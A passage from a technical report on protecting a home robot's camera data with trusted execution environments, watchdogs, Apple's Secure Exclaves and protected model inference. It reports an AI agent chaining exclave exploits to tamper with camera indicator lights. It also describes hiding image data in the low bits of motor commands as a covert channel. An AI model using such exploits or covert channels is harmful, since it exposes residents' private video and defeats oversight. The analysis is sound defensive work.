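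Ringmaster, the newest of these systems, addresses the shortage of ordinary services in the secure world. Its trusted operating system runs Linux as a thread with a time budget and interrupts it when the budget runs out. A protected program can still use Linux to send data or write a file, but it queues the request and continues without waiting for a reply. Habeeb and colleagues tested this on a real drone that had to avoid an obstacle. When the route planner ran as a normal Linux program, killing it made the drone fail the test. When the planner ran under Ringmaster, the drone still avoided the obstacle, even though they exhausted the system's resources and then crashed Linux. They did not test attacks that slow the protected program by flooding the shared memory or cache, both of which the bedroom robot's vision software would use heavily.

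Habeeb and colleagues found few real-world examples of TrustZone ensuring availability, and say that deployed machines mostly use it for secure boot and cryptography. A robot maker who advertises a TEE is therefore probably not promising that the code inside will run on time. Evidence that protected code ran also does not imply that it always will. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2025) presents a system for proving that a function ran on a real-time device, but explicitly excludes guaranteed scheduling when the operating system is compromised.

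### The cost in trusted code

These guarantees add a scheduler, timer code and device drivers to the trusted computing base, and a flaw in any of them could break confidentiality as well as timing. The scheduler can be small. MiniTEE occupies about 6 KB of memory, against 118 KB for OP-TEE, though it also does less. Ringmaster's operating system has about 28,000 lines of code, compared with nearly 40 million for Linux. This comparison slightly overstates Ringmaster's advantage, because a simple checker in the secure world would not rely on Linux either. A program that uses Ringmaster's full standard library must trust another 93,000 lines.

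Drivers are the larger problem. Recording and replaying messages works well for a barometer, which receives the same short commands every time. It would be much harder for a camera that keeps adjusting its exposure, or for the graphics processor that runs the robot's neural network. Wang, Wang and Zhang observe in *Secure and Timely GPU Execution in Cyber-physical Systems* that earlier TEEs with availability guarantees covered only the main processor, and they propose one for graphics processors.

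The objection about trusted code is therefore weak for the motor loop and strong for vision. The bedroom robot's maker could guarantee processor time to the motor loop and the wipe program, which are small, and protect only the confidentiality of the vision software. Malicious software could then deprive the vision software of processor time, but the motor loop would detect that no new targets were arriving and bring the arm to rest. The robot would stop tidying the bedroom, but no video would leak.

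### Stopping when the protected side fails

A scheduler in the secure world protects against a hostile Linux, but the secure world can also crash. *CyFence* puts its recovery policy in the secure state, so the policy survives an attack on the controller but fails if the secure state fails. A safe stop therefore has to depend on something outside the secure state.

The usual device is a watchdog, a timer that acts unless another component keeps resetting it. In the bedroom robot, a separate microcontroller with its own power supply and joint sensors could sit between the main computer and the motors. The protected controller would send this microcontroller a signal every cycle. If the signals stopped, the microcontroller would brake the arm without any key, message or program from the TEE. *SafeTEE* describes a cheaper arrangement that isolates safety and security programs on separate cores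 of one microcontroller. But cores on the same chip usually share a power supply, so one electrical fault could disable both.

The longer the watchdog waits, the farther the arm travels before it starts to brake. Suppose the arm moves at half a metre per second and can brake at five metres per second squared. If the watchdog waits five milliseconds, the arm travels 2.5 millimetres before braking and another 25 millimetres while braking. If the watchdog waits 250 milliseconds, to allow for a long uninterruptible check, the arm travels 125 millimetres before braking.

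Cutting the power can also be an unsafe way to stop a robot. An arm holding a lamp would drop it, and a humanoid would fall over. A walking robot needs something outside the failed component to keep it balanced until it can sit or crouch. The balance layer in a system like Helix 02 reads no images, so it could run on the independent side without moving the bedroom video there. Ringmaster's drone similarly has a separate autopilot that keeps it stable. But before the researchers protected the connection between the main computer and the autopilot, any program on the main computer could crash the drone by ordering the autopilot to shut down the motors. The independent component must therefore reject dangerous commands as well as detect missing ones.

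When the secure world fails, the robot should come to a halt using only its joint and contact sensors, and Linux should still have no access to the camera. If Linux took over the whole job, it would need the camera to continue tidying, and an attacker could then crash the secure world on purpose to get the video.

Restarting the protected program is another option. *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Li, Wang and Zhang, 2025) notes that the common response to a detected attack is to crash the program, which is unacceptable in a machine that has to keep moving. The paper presents Gecko, a system that recovers the program instead. In tests on drone software, a wheeled robot and a robot arm, Gecko added 8.28% runtime overhead. It met only 83.3% of deadlines, so a robot that relied on it would still need the independent stop.

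## Keeping camera and microphone data inside the boundary

Linux must not have access to the bedroom robot's camera, whether the protected side is working or has failed. This is hard to enforce because the main operating system on an ordinary computer controls the camera from startup.

The camera's sensor chip measures light and sends the readings for each video frame over a cable to the robot's main chip. Receiving hardware on the main chip writes the raw frame into memory. An image processor, a circuit separate from the main processor cores, then corrects the colours and noise and writes a finished frame to another part of memory. On some chips, the raw frame goes straight to the image processor. The camera driver, the part of the operating system that runs the camera, then hands the finished frame to the vision program.

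*Fortress* (Yuhala, Ménétrey and colleagues, 2023) explains the two mechanisms that connect a driver to its device. The device's control registers appear to the processor as memory addresses, and the driver configures the device by writing to them, so whoever controls the registers decides where the images go. The data usually travels by direct memory access (DMA), which puts it in memory without passing it through the processor, and an interrupt signals the driver when the transfer is complete.

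| Stage | What happens to the frame | What Linux can normally do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor chip | Measures light and sends raw numbers down a cable | Turn the sensor on and choose its settings, but not read the cable |
| Receiving hardware | Writes the raw frame to memory | Choose the address and read the raw frame |
| Image processor | Writes the finished frame to memory and measures brightness | Read the finished frame and the brightness figures |
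| Driver | Passes the frame on | Read everything, since the driver is part of Linux |
| Vision program | Finds the sock, the bed and the person | Read the program's memory |

Linux can read the frame at every stage after the cable. Running only the vision program in the secure world protects the last copy of each frame, but Linux can still read the earlier ones, so isolation has to start at the receiving hardware. The brightness figures are easy to overlook because they are not images, but anyone who reads them can tell when somebody turns on a bedside lamp. Sound takes a shorter path, with no image processor, and Linux can read it at the same kinds of points.

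### Assigning a device to the secure world

Fortress is a research design that moves this path into the secure world, and Yuhala and colleagues built it for a microphone connection on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an older relative of the bedroom robot's computer. It works as follows:

1. The maker signs the device tree, a file that lists the register addresses and memory of every device. Secure boot checks the signature, so an intruder cannot substitute other addresses.
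2. During start-up, trusted firmware sets a hardware filter, the TrustZone address space controller, to refuse the normal world any access to the microphone's registers and DMA memory.
3. A trusted part of the driver, inside OP-TEE, reads the sound into secure buffers and passes it to a trusted application.
4. The trusted application encrypts the sound or filters it, and gives only the result to Linux to send over the network.

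The filter could match speech against a fixed list of voice commands and drop any sentence it does not recognise. "Turn off the light" would then leave the device as a command number, without the surrounding conversation. Linux handles the network connection, so it would still have access to the time each command was sent.

All of this depends on the address space controller, which some chips lack. Yuhala and colleagues point out that the Raspberry Pi 3 doesn't have one and so cannot secure memory with TrustZone. Hasan and Mohan used that board for Contego-TEE. Their timings are still useful, but a product built on it would not keep Linux out of the checker's memory.

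To keep the trusted computing base small, the researchers split the driver by hand. They moved the code that handles the sound or the protected memory, about 67% of the driver, into OP-TEE and left the rest, such as power management, in Linux. Splitting a large driver this way is error-prone, but mistakes should not expose the sound, because the hardware blocks Linux from accessing the protected memory. If the developers leave code in Linux that belongs in OP-TEE, the microphone stops working.

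Reading or writing a device register took the same time in both worlds. But copying data from the secure kernel to the trusted application took on average about 113 times as long as the equivalent copy in Linux, and about 10,000 times as long when the test also flushed the processor's caches.

A microphone produces little data, so a slow copy is acceptable, but the bedroom robot's camera produces 2.8 MB every 33 milliseconds. If Linux could copy a frame at 10 GB/s, it would take 0.28 milliseconds. A copy that took 113 times as long would need 31 milliseconds, almost the whole interval between frames. The true penalty would probably be smaller, because part of the overhead is fixed per call and matters less for a large frame. A designer could also avoid the copy by letting the vision program read the driver's buffer directly.

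Yuhala and colleagues did not build a camera version of Fortress. One would need the sensor's control bus, the receiving hardware, the image processor and all their buffers on the secure side, and the robot's maker would first have to confirm that the T5000 allows this. Fortress leaves side channels and denial of service out of scope, and it cannot detect false sensor input.

### Apple's Secure Exclaves

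Apple's HomeView, a home device introduced in autumn 2026 and already on sale, does something similar with a camera. It watches and listens continuously so that it can recognise up to six people. *Apple Explains How HomeView Keeps Camera Data Private* (MacRumors, 2026) reports that on 12 November Apple said it protects the data with Secure Exclaves, isolated compartments that can use the full power of the main processor. HomeView is not a robot, and nearly everything known about its privacy comes from Apple.

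Tsai (2026), in *Secure Exclaves and Ambient Sensing*, quotes Apple's central claim that the main operating system, apps and Apple itself cannot access data processed in an exclave. Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple details Secure Exclaves, isolated runtimes for camera and microphone data*, summarises the design. Exclaves run under their own operating system, built on a microkernel (a very small kernel that leaves most services to separate programs) that Apple adapted from the one in its security coprocessor. The Secure Page Table Monitor, which has more privilege than the main kernel, controls which memory the main system and the exclaves can each reach. An intruder who takes over the main kernel must still go through the monitor to get memory, and the monitor blocks access to pages that belong to an exclave.

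The system has two modes. In ambient mode, the exclaves process sound and video but release only specified metadata. In active mode, such as during a video call, the full data can go to the main operating system, and an indicator shows this to the user.

Mac OTAKARA's *常時マイク・カメラオンの時代に、Appleはいかにして「プライバシーの矛盾」を破綻させずに解決したのか？* (2026), a detailed Japanese summary of Apple's paper, follows a frame through ambient mode:

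- A camera exclave receives the frame, looks for faces and cuts out the area around each one. It tells the main operating system that somebody may be there, without sending the picture.
- A recognition exclave has the face model run on Apple's neural-network hardware, through a queue reserved for exclaves.
- The recognition exclave compares the result with the enrolled faces and calculates a confidence score.
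- The main operating system receives a person's ID, a position and the score. Apple says the exclaves then discard the raw images and sound, though how thoroughly discarded data disappears is a separate matter.

The connections between compartments are fixed as well. Mac OTAKARA reports that messages can contain only data types defined in advance, such as numbers and items from a fixed list. A start-up program assigns the permitted connections according to a plan set when Apple built the software. It then deletes itself, and no remaining component can open a new connection.

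A robot maker could copy much of this design, but not the scheduling. Like OP-TEE, the exclaves' microkernel has no scheduler of its own and depends on the main kernel for processor time. That is acceptable for recognising faces but not for running a motor loop.

### The indicator, and an announced attack on it

Ambient mode shows no indicator. A light that came on whenever HomeView processed an image would never go off, and people would stop noticing it. MacTechNews' *Apple nennt Details zur HomeView-Personenerkennung über die "Secure Exclaves"* reports Apple's justification that only minimal information leaves the exclaves in this mode. The light therefore shows whether the full pictures can reach the rest of the system, though most people would expect it to show whether the camera is on. The bedroom robot would need the same rule, since its camera runs for the whole 20 minutes. Its light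 could come on if, say, a remote technician asked to see the video.

According to Pogorelec, a controller in Apple's design releases the full data only after confirming that the indicator is on and has been visible for long enough. On HomeView, the controller drives the indicator light directly and makes sure it is bright enough. The iPhone draws its indicator as a dot on the screen, and an exclave checks that the dot's pixels are bright and that nearby pixels do not obscure them.

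Apple's *Mac on-screen camera indicator light* describes a laptop design that should stop even software with full control of the main kernel from using the camera without lighting an on-screen dot. Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo’s On-Screen Camera Indicator* (2026) describes first assuming that a separate lamp would be safer than a dot drawn by software, then abandoning that assumption.

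Outside researchers have confirmed parts of the architecture. *Modern iOS Security Features* (2025) reverse-engineered the memory monitor and the way exclaves communicate, when official information was, in its words, "extremely limited". The description of *Beyond XNU* (2026), a talk at the security conference Recon, also reports a separate microkernel and isolated components that the main kernel contacts through defined interfaces. The main evidence that HomeView discards every frame is still Apple's own statement.

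The security researcher Stefan Esser will present a challenge to this isolation at the Black Hat Asia conference. *Exclave Exploitation and the Camera Indicator Lights* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the abstract of his talk. According to the abstract, the work began with one bug in one exclave service, which gave a foothold on older devices. An AI agent then kept finding more bugs until the researchers could run their own code on the newest devices too. They combined the bugs to move from one exclave to the next, and the indicator light became their goal. The talk will discuss what it takes to tinker with the lights and what this means for the protection. The quoted passage does not mention stolen video.

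Mac OTAKARA reports that Apple has formally verified its microkernel. The proof does not cover the services that run on the kernel, and Esser's first bug was in those services.

### How much motor commands can carry

HomeView can keep its output small because it reports who is present. The simplest such product is a presence detector, which outputs one bit for "somebody" or "nobody". A robot, however, has to turn camera images into movement, and its commands depend on those images in many small ways. If the motor software runs in the normal world, as it might in a layered design, all those commands cross the boundary.

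The number of bits they could carry is easy to calculate. For n joints, b bits per joint command and f commands a second, the limit is

R = n × b × f

Suppose the bedroom robot has an arm with seven joints and uses 16 bits for each joint's angle. At 1,000 commands a second, R is 112,000 bits a second. The table applies this to a compressed photograph of 50 kB, or 400,000 bits. All the output formats are illustrative assumptions.

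| What crosses the boundary | Upper limit | Time to send one photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Presence, once a second | 1 bit/s | 4.6 days |
| A named action and a hand position, once a second | 29 bits/s | 3.8 hours |
| Joint targets, 20 times a second | 2,240 bits/s | 3 minutes |
| Joint targets, 200 times a second | 22,400 bits/s | 18 seconds |
| Motor commands, 1,000 times a second | 112,000 bits/s | 3.6 seconds |

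At the fastest rate, the commands for one tidy-up could hold 336 photographs. They could not hold the raw video, which is nearly 6,000 times larger than the commands.

These figures are capacities, and a capacity is an upper limit on a leak. In the language of information theory, if V is the video and M is the sequence of commands over a time t, then

I(V; M) ≤ H(M) ≤ R × t

I(V; M) is the information that the commands carry about the video, and H(M) is their total information. I(V; M) can be no larger than H(M), which can be no larger than the commands' length in bits. An ordinary policy stays far below that limit because an arm moves smoothly. Each command is nearly predictable from the last few, and most of the possible bit patterns would make the arm jerk or hit something.

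A dishonest manufacturer, or an intruder who has exploited a bug in the vision software, could deliberately get closer to the limit by hiding image data in the last two bits of every joint command. With 16 bits for a full turn, this shifts a joint by at most 0.016 degrees, or about 0.2 millimetres at the end of a 70-centimetre arm, which nobody watching would notice. Linux receives the exact numbers, so it could collect 14,000 bits a second and reassemble a photograph in about 29 seconds.

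Honest commands also leak information, and the number of bits is a poor measure of how serious the leak is. If the arm keeps steering around something in the bed at three in the afternoon, the commands show that somebody is lying there. That takes very few bits, but it may be what the householder most wanted to keep private. A low channel capacity prevents a film or photograph from leaking, but a fact this small can still get out.

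### Narrowing the output

The most direct remedy is to reserve the motor connection for the secure world so that Linux cannot read the commands. This also gives the secure world the exclusive control that the motor checkers on the Raspberry Pi lacked. It adds the motor drivers to the trusted computing base, and it works only if Linux also cannot read the joint sensors or infer the movements from an accelerometer or the battery current. People in the room can still watch the arm, but most of them can already see the bed.

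When data must cross to Linux, the designer can restrict it to a small set of messages, much as Apple does with its message types. The 29-bit row in the table assumes 64 named actions (6 bits) and a hand position to the nearest centimetre within a two-metre cube (23 bits). Software outside the boundary then calculates the joint movements. Over 20 minutes this lets out about 4 kB, too little for the photograph but enough for a crude thumbnail or a page of text. The robot performs the task less well because the hand gets a new target only once a second. If a sock slides off the bed or a cat walks under the arm, the robot reacts late, unless a contact sensor outside the boundary stops it first.

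Rounding joint angles reduces the capacity less than sending them less often, and it loses precision. Cutting each angle from 16 bits to 10 lowers the capacity by only 38%, while the smallest step grows from 0.0055 to 0.35 degrees, or about 4 millimetres at the end of the arm for each joint. Each bit removed lowers the capacity by the same amount but doubles the step. Sending joint targets 20 times a second instead of 1,000 cuts the capacity by 98% and keeps full precision, but a correction may have to wait up to 50 milliseconds. Rounding does destroy data hidden in the last few bits, as long as a separate small program does it. A compromised policy could skip the rounding if left to do it itself, or hide its data in the remaining digits.

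That small program could go further and draw its own smooth curve through the policy's targets, then send points from the curve, so that little of the policy's fine detail would get through. But the program has to wait for the next target before it can draw the curve, which adds delay, and smoothing would remove sudden movements that the robot sometimes needs. The program should also send points on a fixed schedule, because a policy that controls the timing can use it to encode information.

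Auditing is the remaining option. The secure side could run a second copy of the policy on the same images and compare the commands. If an intruder had altered the first copy, the commands would differ, provided that the policy always gives the same output for the same input. This doubles the computation on a machine that already has trouble running some policies, and it cannot catch a manufacturer that built the hidden encoding into both copies. To detect that, an outsider would have to examine the policy itself or compare its commands with the images afterwards, but the robot is supposed to have erased the images by then.

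## Running the robot's neural network in protected memory

Narrow outputs and audits both depend on the robot's policy running inside the boundary. This is hard because a modern policy needs gigabytes of memory and a graphics processor, while engineers designed secure worlds for small programs on the main processor.

In *vla.cpp*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran eleven policies on ordinary computers with no protection. On a consumer graphics card, the smallest used about 1.4 GB and π0 about 5.7 GB. The largest needed about 16 GB on an Apple computer. The Jetson Thor's secure world has 80 MB by default, according to a forum reply to somnus2021 in *Does OP-TEE on Jetson Thor support hardware-accelerated encryption and decryption?* That would hold about one second of raw bedroom video. The reply names the configuration file that sets the size, so a maker may be able to raise it. But when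 the owner of an older Jetson asked in *What are the maximal heap size and stack size for Trusted Applications* about storing gigabytes in the secure world, they were told this "may not be the use-case we have considered and tested".

Policies also run very slowly without a graphics processor. Nguyen and colleagues timed six policies on a laptop's main processor, where each call took 2.1 to 9 seconds. On the graphics processor, 90% of calls to the same policies took about 0.2 seconds or less. The small policy in *Lite VLA* (2025) took about 11 seconds per call on a Raspberry Pi 4.

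Designers have tried three solutions: running the whole model in the TEE on the main processor, protecting only selected parts of the model, and extending the isolation to an accelerator. The accelerator may be a graphics processor or a neural processing unit (NPU), a circuit built for neural networks.

### Whose secret the TEE keeps

A running model involves three kinds of data: weights, inputs and intermediate results. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training. The bedroom robot's inputs are camera images, joint positions and an instruction. The intermediate results are the numbers each layer passes to the next. Those from the early layers can still contain much of the image.

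The company that made the model wants to hide the weights from competitors, while a resident wants to hide the images and everything derived from them. The most likely thief of the weights is someone who owns the device. Research has mostly focused on the company's needs. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 peer-reviewed works on models that run on users' own devices. About half of the defences addressed model theft, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers. Roughly a third of the attack papers concerned inputs altered to fool a model, and the review found no defence papers for these.

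The focus on weights makes sense for a phone whose owner supplies the input and already knows what is in it. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write in *TensorShield* that "protecting users' private inputs is unnecessary" because the model runs on the user's device. A home robot films people who have no control over its software, so its designers cannot assume that inputs need no protection.

The table shows what malicious software in control of Linux could learn under each solution.

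| Design | Weights | Camera images | Intermediate results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model in the TEE, on the main processor | Hidden | Hidden if they arrive by a protected path | Hidden |
| Selected parts in the TEE | Partly exposed or disguised | Usually exposed | Exposed unless masked |
| Whole model in the TEE, with an isolated accelerator | Hidden | Hidden if they arrive by a protected path | Hidden, except for sizes and timing |

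Protecting the weights can even work against the resident. Somebody has to examine the policy to find out whether it hides image data in its motor commands, and a TEE that keeps the weights from the owner also keeps them from an examiner the owner hires.

### The whole model on the main processor

Putting the whole model in the TEE avoids having to decide which parts are sensitive. Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with Arm CCA in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*. The model ran in a confidential virtual machine, which Arm calls a realm. The realms tested had between 300 MB and 3.65 GB of memory.

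The researchers ran eight models, from a 9 MB image classifier to a chat model of about 1.2 GB, in a realm and in an ordinary virtual machine. They had no CCA hardware, so they counted instructions on Arm's simulator. The realm needed 17 to 22% more instructions than the virtual machine. One important cause is timer interrupts, which force exits from the realm through an extra layer of firmware. Passing data in and out often took about twice as many instructions in the realm, but it was a tiny part of the work.

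Abdollahi and colleagues call these figures preliminary because the simulator does not model caches and memory delays accurately. The real slowdown could be well above or below 22%. According to the survey *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), memory traffic is the main limit on robot policies running on small computers, since the weights have to stream from memory repeatedly while sensor data competes for the same connection.

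The trial also measured a privacy benefit for people in the training data. Hiding the model in a realm lowered an attacker's success rate by an average of 8.3 percentage points when guessing whether a given example was in the training set. The model's inputs were not protected, because an ordinary program outside the realm passed them in through shared files. On the bedroom robot, this setup would expose every camera frame to Linux.

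Arm plans to let realms control devices directly, which could protect the camera path and also give realms an accelerator. Until then, a realm can use only the main processor. If the 22% slowdown held in practice, the fastest of the six policies on the laptop would take 2.6 seconds per call instead of 2.1. If other Thor boards are like the one on which a user found CCA turned off, the bedroom robot's maker could not use a realm at present.

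### Protecting part of the model

Partial schemes keep the most sensitive parts of a model in the TEE and leave the rest outside, where the graphics processor can run it. Early schemes chose whole layers by their position in the network, while TensorShield chooses individual tensors, the blocks of weights within layers, by simulating an attempt to steal the model.

The simulated thief copies the exposed tensors, fills the gaps from a public model of the same design, and trains the result on the real model's answers. A tensor is worth protecting if it contributes a lot and the public model has no good substitute. Sun and colleagues therefore score each tensor as

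score = importance × (1 − similarity)

Importance is the average contribution of the tensor's weights to reducing the training error. Similarity measures how much the private and public models rely on the same parts of an image at that tensor. TensorShield protects more tensors, starting with the highest-scoring, until the thief does at most one percentage point better than against a fully hidden model. Hiding about 8% of the weights was enough for ResNet18, an image classifier. An older scheme hid more than 85% of them, all in the deeper layers, and still failed to protect the model.

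The table shows how long ResNet18 took per image on a mobile development board with 64 MB of secure memory.

| Image size | Whole model in the TEE | TensorShield |
|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 pixels | 0.30 s | 0.12 s |
| 128 by 128 | 1.37 s | 0.63 s |
| 224 by 224 | 3.82 s | 0.86 s |

TensorShield was faster at every size, but nearly a second per image is slow for a network far smaller than any of the eleven policies. Sun and colleagues tested only image classifiers and left large language models for future work.

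TensorShield does little to protect a resident's privacy because it masks intermediate results only where they would help an attacker work out what was in the training data. In the test with 128-pixel images, it masked the results of only the last two tensors. Earlier results, which are closer to the original image, could pass through Linux unmasked.

Masking can in principle hide the images too. Much of a neural network's work consists of multiplying an input x by a table of weights W. The TEE can add random numbers r to the input and send x + r to the graphics processor, which returns W(x + r). The TEE then subtracts Wr, which it has calculated in advance:

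W(x + r) − Wr = Wx

The graphics processor never sees x. But the TEE still has to run the operations this trick does not cover, so data moves between the two throughout the calculation. Sun and colleagues report that refreshing the masks in one earlier scheme added 150 to 160% to the running time.

New random numbers also require a new Wr, which takes as much computation as the multiplication the TEE was trying to avoid. Designers can save time by reusing a prepared stock of random numbers, but *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack on such a system that recovers all the weights, layer by layer. Other schemes disguise the weights by shuffling, rescaling or adding to them. ArrowCloak, one of the more elaborate schemes, combined all three, but *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) breaks it. Partial protection is therefore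 a poor choice for the bedroom robot, because the fast versions leave the images exposed and masking everything is slow unless the designer takes shortcuts that have already failed to protect weights.

### Lending the accelerator to the secure world

In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) run a whole language model in TrustZone and let it use an NPU. They built the system on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small computer with 16 GB of memory. Their largest model, Llama-3-8B, takes up about 8 GB. They assume the attacker has taken over the main operating system and wants to steal the weights.

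Without their improvements, preparing the TEE and loading this model takes 11.6 seconds. Processing a prompt of 512 tokens (a few hundred words) on the main processor then takes another 164 seconds before the first word of the answer appears. TZ-LLM shortens this as follows:

1. The secure world asks Linux for more memory. TrustZone's memory controller can protect only eight regions, each of which must be unbroken, so Linux has to move other programs' data out of the way. The secure world checks that the new block adjoins the one it already holds.
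2. Linux loads encrypted weights from storage directly into the new block, which is still open to it.
3. The secure world closes the block to Linux, decrypts the weights and checks that nobody has altered them.
4. These steps overlap with the computation. A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the system can prepare later layers while the early ones run.
5. The secure world borrows the NPU for each protected job and then returns it.
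6. Afterwards, the secure world gives memory back as Linux needs it, starting with the last layers. It clears each block first. The early layers can stay in place to give the next request a quick start.

Sharing the NPU is the most delicate step. The full driver and the parts of Linux it depends on come to more than 60,000 lines of code, too much to add to the trusted computing base. TZ-LLM leaves that driver in Linux and adds a second driver, of about 1,000 lines, to the secure world. The second driver only starts protected jobs and detects when they finish. Linux keeps the queue of jobs, with an empty placeholder for each protected one.

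When a placeholder's turn comes, the secure driver blocks Linux from the NPU's control registers, waits for any running Linux job to end, and only then gives the NPU access to secure memory. Otherwise, a Linux job still running on the NPU could copy the weights out. Using this small driver also avoids the 32 milliseconds needed to restart a full driver at each switch.

Wang and colleagues tested four models. They measured the time to the first word on three sets of realistic prompts and the speed of later words on a fixed prompt.

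| Measure | Compared with | TZ-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first word | The basic method in the TEE | 76 to 91% shorter |
| Time to first word | Unprotected model, loaded from storage | 5 to 28% longer |
| Speed of later words | Unprotected model | 1 to 5% slower |

On two of the prompt sets, the first word took 8 to 21% longer than with an unprotected model already in memory. On the third, which had shorter prompts, loading accounted for most of the delay and the overhead was 2.5 to 3.7 times. A robot could avoid most of this by loading its policy before the task and keeping it in memory for the full 20 minutes. The main remaining overhead would be switching the NPU between worlds, which took 1.6 to 2.7% of the time to the first word and 2.3 to 5.7% of the time for later words.

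In TZ-LLM, an ordinary Linux program sends the prompt and receives the answer. To protect the bedroom video, a robot would also need a secure path from the camera to the model, as in the Fortress microphone design. The barrier that hides the weights would then also hide the images and intermediate results. Linux would still have access to the sizes of the tensors and the duration of each NPU job. According to Wang and colleagues, this information may reveal the model's structure but not its weights. On a robot, the job durations could also reveal something about the room if the policy took longer on some images than others, so the policy should do the same amount of work on every frame.

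TZ-LLM does not guarantee availability because Linux still schedules the threads and the NPU. The robot would therefore still need a separately protected motor loop.

### Whether the robot could keep up

The effect of a slower policy depends on how many actions it produces per call. For a robot that waits for each batch, Nguyen and colleagues estimate the number of actions per second as

f = S / (L + S × Δt)

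where S is the number of actions the robot performs from each batch, L is the time per call and Δt is the time per action. The table applies this to an illustrative policy that takes 100 milliseconds per call without protection, on a robot that spends 50 milliseconds on each action. The accelerator rows use overheads from TZ-LLM, and the last row uses the 2.6 seconds estimated for a realm.

| How the policy runs | Time per call | Actions a second, batches of 25 | Actions a second, batches of 4 |
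|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator, no protection | 100 ms | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| Isolated accelerator, 5% slower | 105 ms | 18.5 | 13.1 |
| Isolated accelerator, 28% slower | 128 ms | 18.1 | 12.2 |
| Main processor, in a realm | 2,600 ms | 6.5 | 1.4 |

Robots can sometimes tolerate long calls. Nguyen and colleagues added delays of up to two seconds before each batch of actions on a real robot, and it succeeded in at least nine of ten attempts at every delay. But the scenes hardly changed while the robot worked, and ten attempts per delay are too few to detect a modest effect. Larger batches reduce the waiting but make the robot act for longer without looking. In a simulation with another policy, the robot succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts when it looked again after 16 actions, but in 19 of 50 when it looked again after 50.

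Policies that choose one action per image can tolerate less slowdown. *LiteVLA-Edge* (Williams, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small policy of this kind took 150.5 milliseconds per decision on a Jetson Orin, or 6.6 decisions a second. The paper gives 6 to 10 a second as the minimum for correcting a movement by sight. The rate would fall to 6.3 a second if each decision took 5% longer, and to 5.2, below that minimum, if each took 28% longer.

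An isolated accelerator should therefore be fast enough for most policies that act several times a second. The main processor alone is too slow, except for slow tasks among stationary objects. These estimates are based on language models running on a different chip. Nobody appears to have published results from running a full robot policy, from camera image to action, inside a TEE. Nguyen et al. and Williams et al. both ran their policies unprotected.

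### What a Jetson offers today

The bedroom robot's computer has a TEE but no supported way to extend it to the graphics processor. NVIDIA supplies OP-TEE 4.6.0 with its current Linux release for the Thor and Orin computers. The sample programs cover keys, disk encryption and decrypting start-up files, and none runs a neural network.

An ordinary trusted application on a Jetson cannot operate hardware by itself. NVIDIA's *Trusted Application and Client Application Development* suggests providing access to drivers through a pseudo trusted application, which runs with the privileges of the secure operating system. A bug in a graphics driver running with those privileges could expose the whole secure world. TZ-LLM reduces this risk by running its small NPU driver with fewer privileges. A robot maker would have to establish that Thor's graphics processor can switch safely between the normal and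 secure worlds before copying this design.

NVIDIA's own confidential mode would be simpler, but according to the reply in *Enabling NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) and TDISP on Jetson AGX Thor*, it works only on discrete graphics processors, which are separate from the main chip. NVIDIA's release notes list support for its Hopper and Blackwell processors, including a server version of the RTX PRO 6000. Thor's graphics processor also uses the Blackwell design, but that does not guarantee support. The GB10 also combines an Arm processor with Blackwell graphics, and it doesn't support the feature either, according to a reply in *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*.

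On Thor, NVIDIA's JetPack 7.2 software can divide the graphics processor into "isolated" partitions and reserve one for control, perception or safety-critical work. NVIDIA describes the benefits as predictability and reliability. The partitions could stop a chat model from slowing down the policy, but ordinary software assigns programs to them, so they don't protect the policy from Linux.

The maker could instead run a small vision network in the secure world and release only the position of the next sock. The CCA trial included a 16 MB image classifier, and a network of that size could fit within 80 MB along with a few frames. The robot would understand much less of the room than with a large policy. Alternatively, a server in the hall cupboard with a supported graphics processor could run a full-sized policy. The robot's secure world would check the server's attestation and encrypt each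 frame before Linux sent it.

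## What "in memory only" means

Whether the policy runs on the robot or on a server in the hall cupboard, each camera frame has to sit in some computer's memory while the policy works on it. The second premise of the privacy promise is that task data exists nowhere else. A manufacturer might advertise this as "processed in memory only", a phrase that runs together three claims:

1. The robot never writes task data to storage, meaning a drive, a memory card or anything else that keeps its contents without power.
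2. The data disappears when the memory loses power.
3. Nobody outside the contained part can read the data while it is in memory.

A robot can meet any of these without meeting the others. One with no storage drive meets the first, but malicious software may still be able to copy frames out of its memory. One that processes every frame in the secure world meets the third with respect to that software, but a trusted application could still save a recording to an encrypted file.

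### How data reaches storage without anyone saving it

An ordinary Linux computer copies parts of its memory to storage for several reasons besides saving a file:

- Swap: when memory runs short, Linux moves data that programs have not used recently onto the drive. Some systems compress this data and keep it in memory instead.
- Crash dumps: when a program fails, the system can save a copy of the program's memory for the developers. If the vision program crashes, the copy may contain several frames.
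- Debug logs: programs write notes about what they are doing. A line such as "person detected, bed, 15:04" is task data.
- Message recordings: ROS 2 comes with a tool that records the messages between a robot's programs so that engineers can replay them. If it records the camera's messages, it records the video.
- Caches: programs keep copies of things they expect to need again, such as the images a robot uses to recognise a room.
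- Hibernation: the computer copies its working memory to the drive before switching off, and loads it back later.

A maker can turn all of these off, or make the drive read-only during the task, but an intruder who controls Linux can turn them back on. Isolation gives stronger protection because Linux cannot swap, dump or hibernate secure memory that it cannot read. Linux can still record data that passes between the secure and normal worlds, so if the motor software runs in the normal world, a forgotten message recording could hold every joint command from the bedroom.

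### Leftovers in the graphics processor

A frame also passes through buffers in the camera hardware, and the graphics processor makes further copies as it runs the policy. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed that on some graphics processors from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination, one program could read data that another had left in local memory, a small, fast scratch area. Trail of Bits used the leak to listen in on another user's conversation with a language model, even when the two users' programs ran in separate containers.

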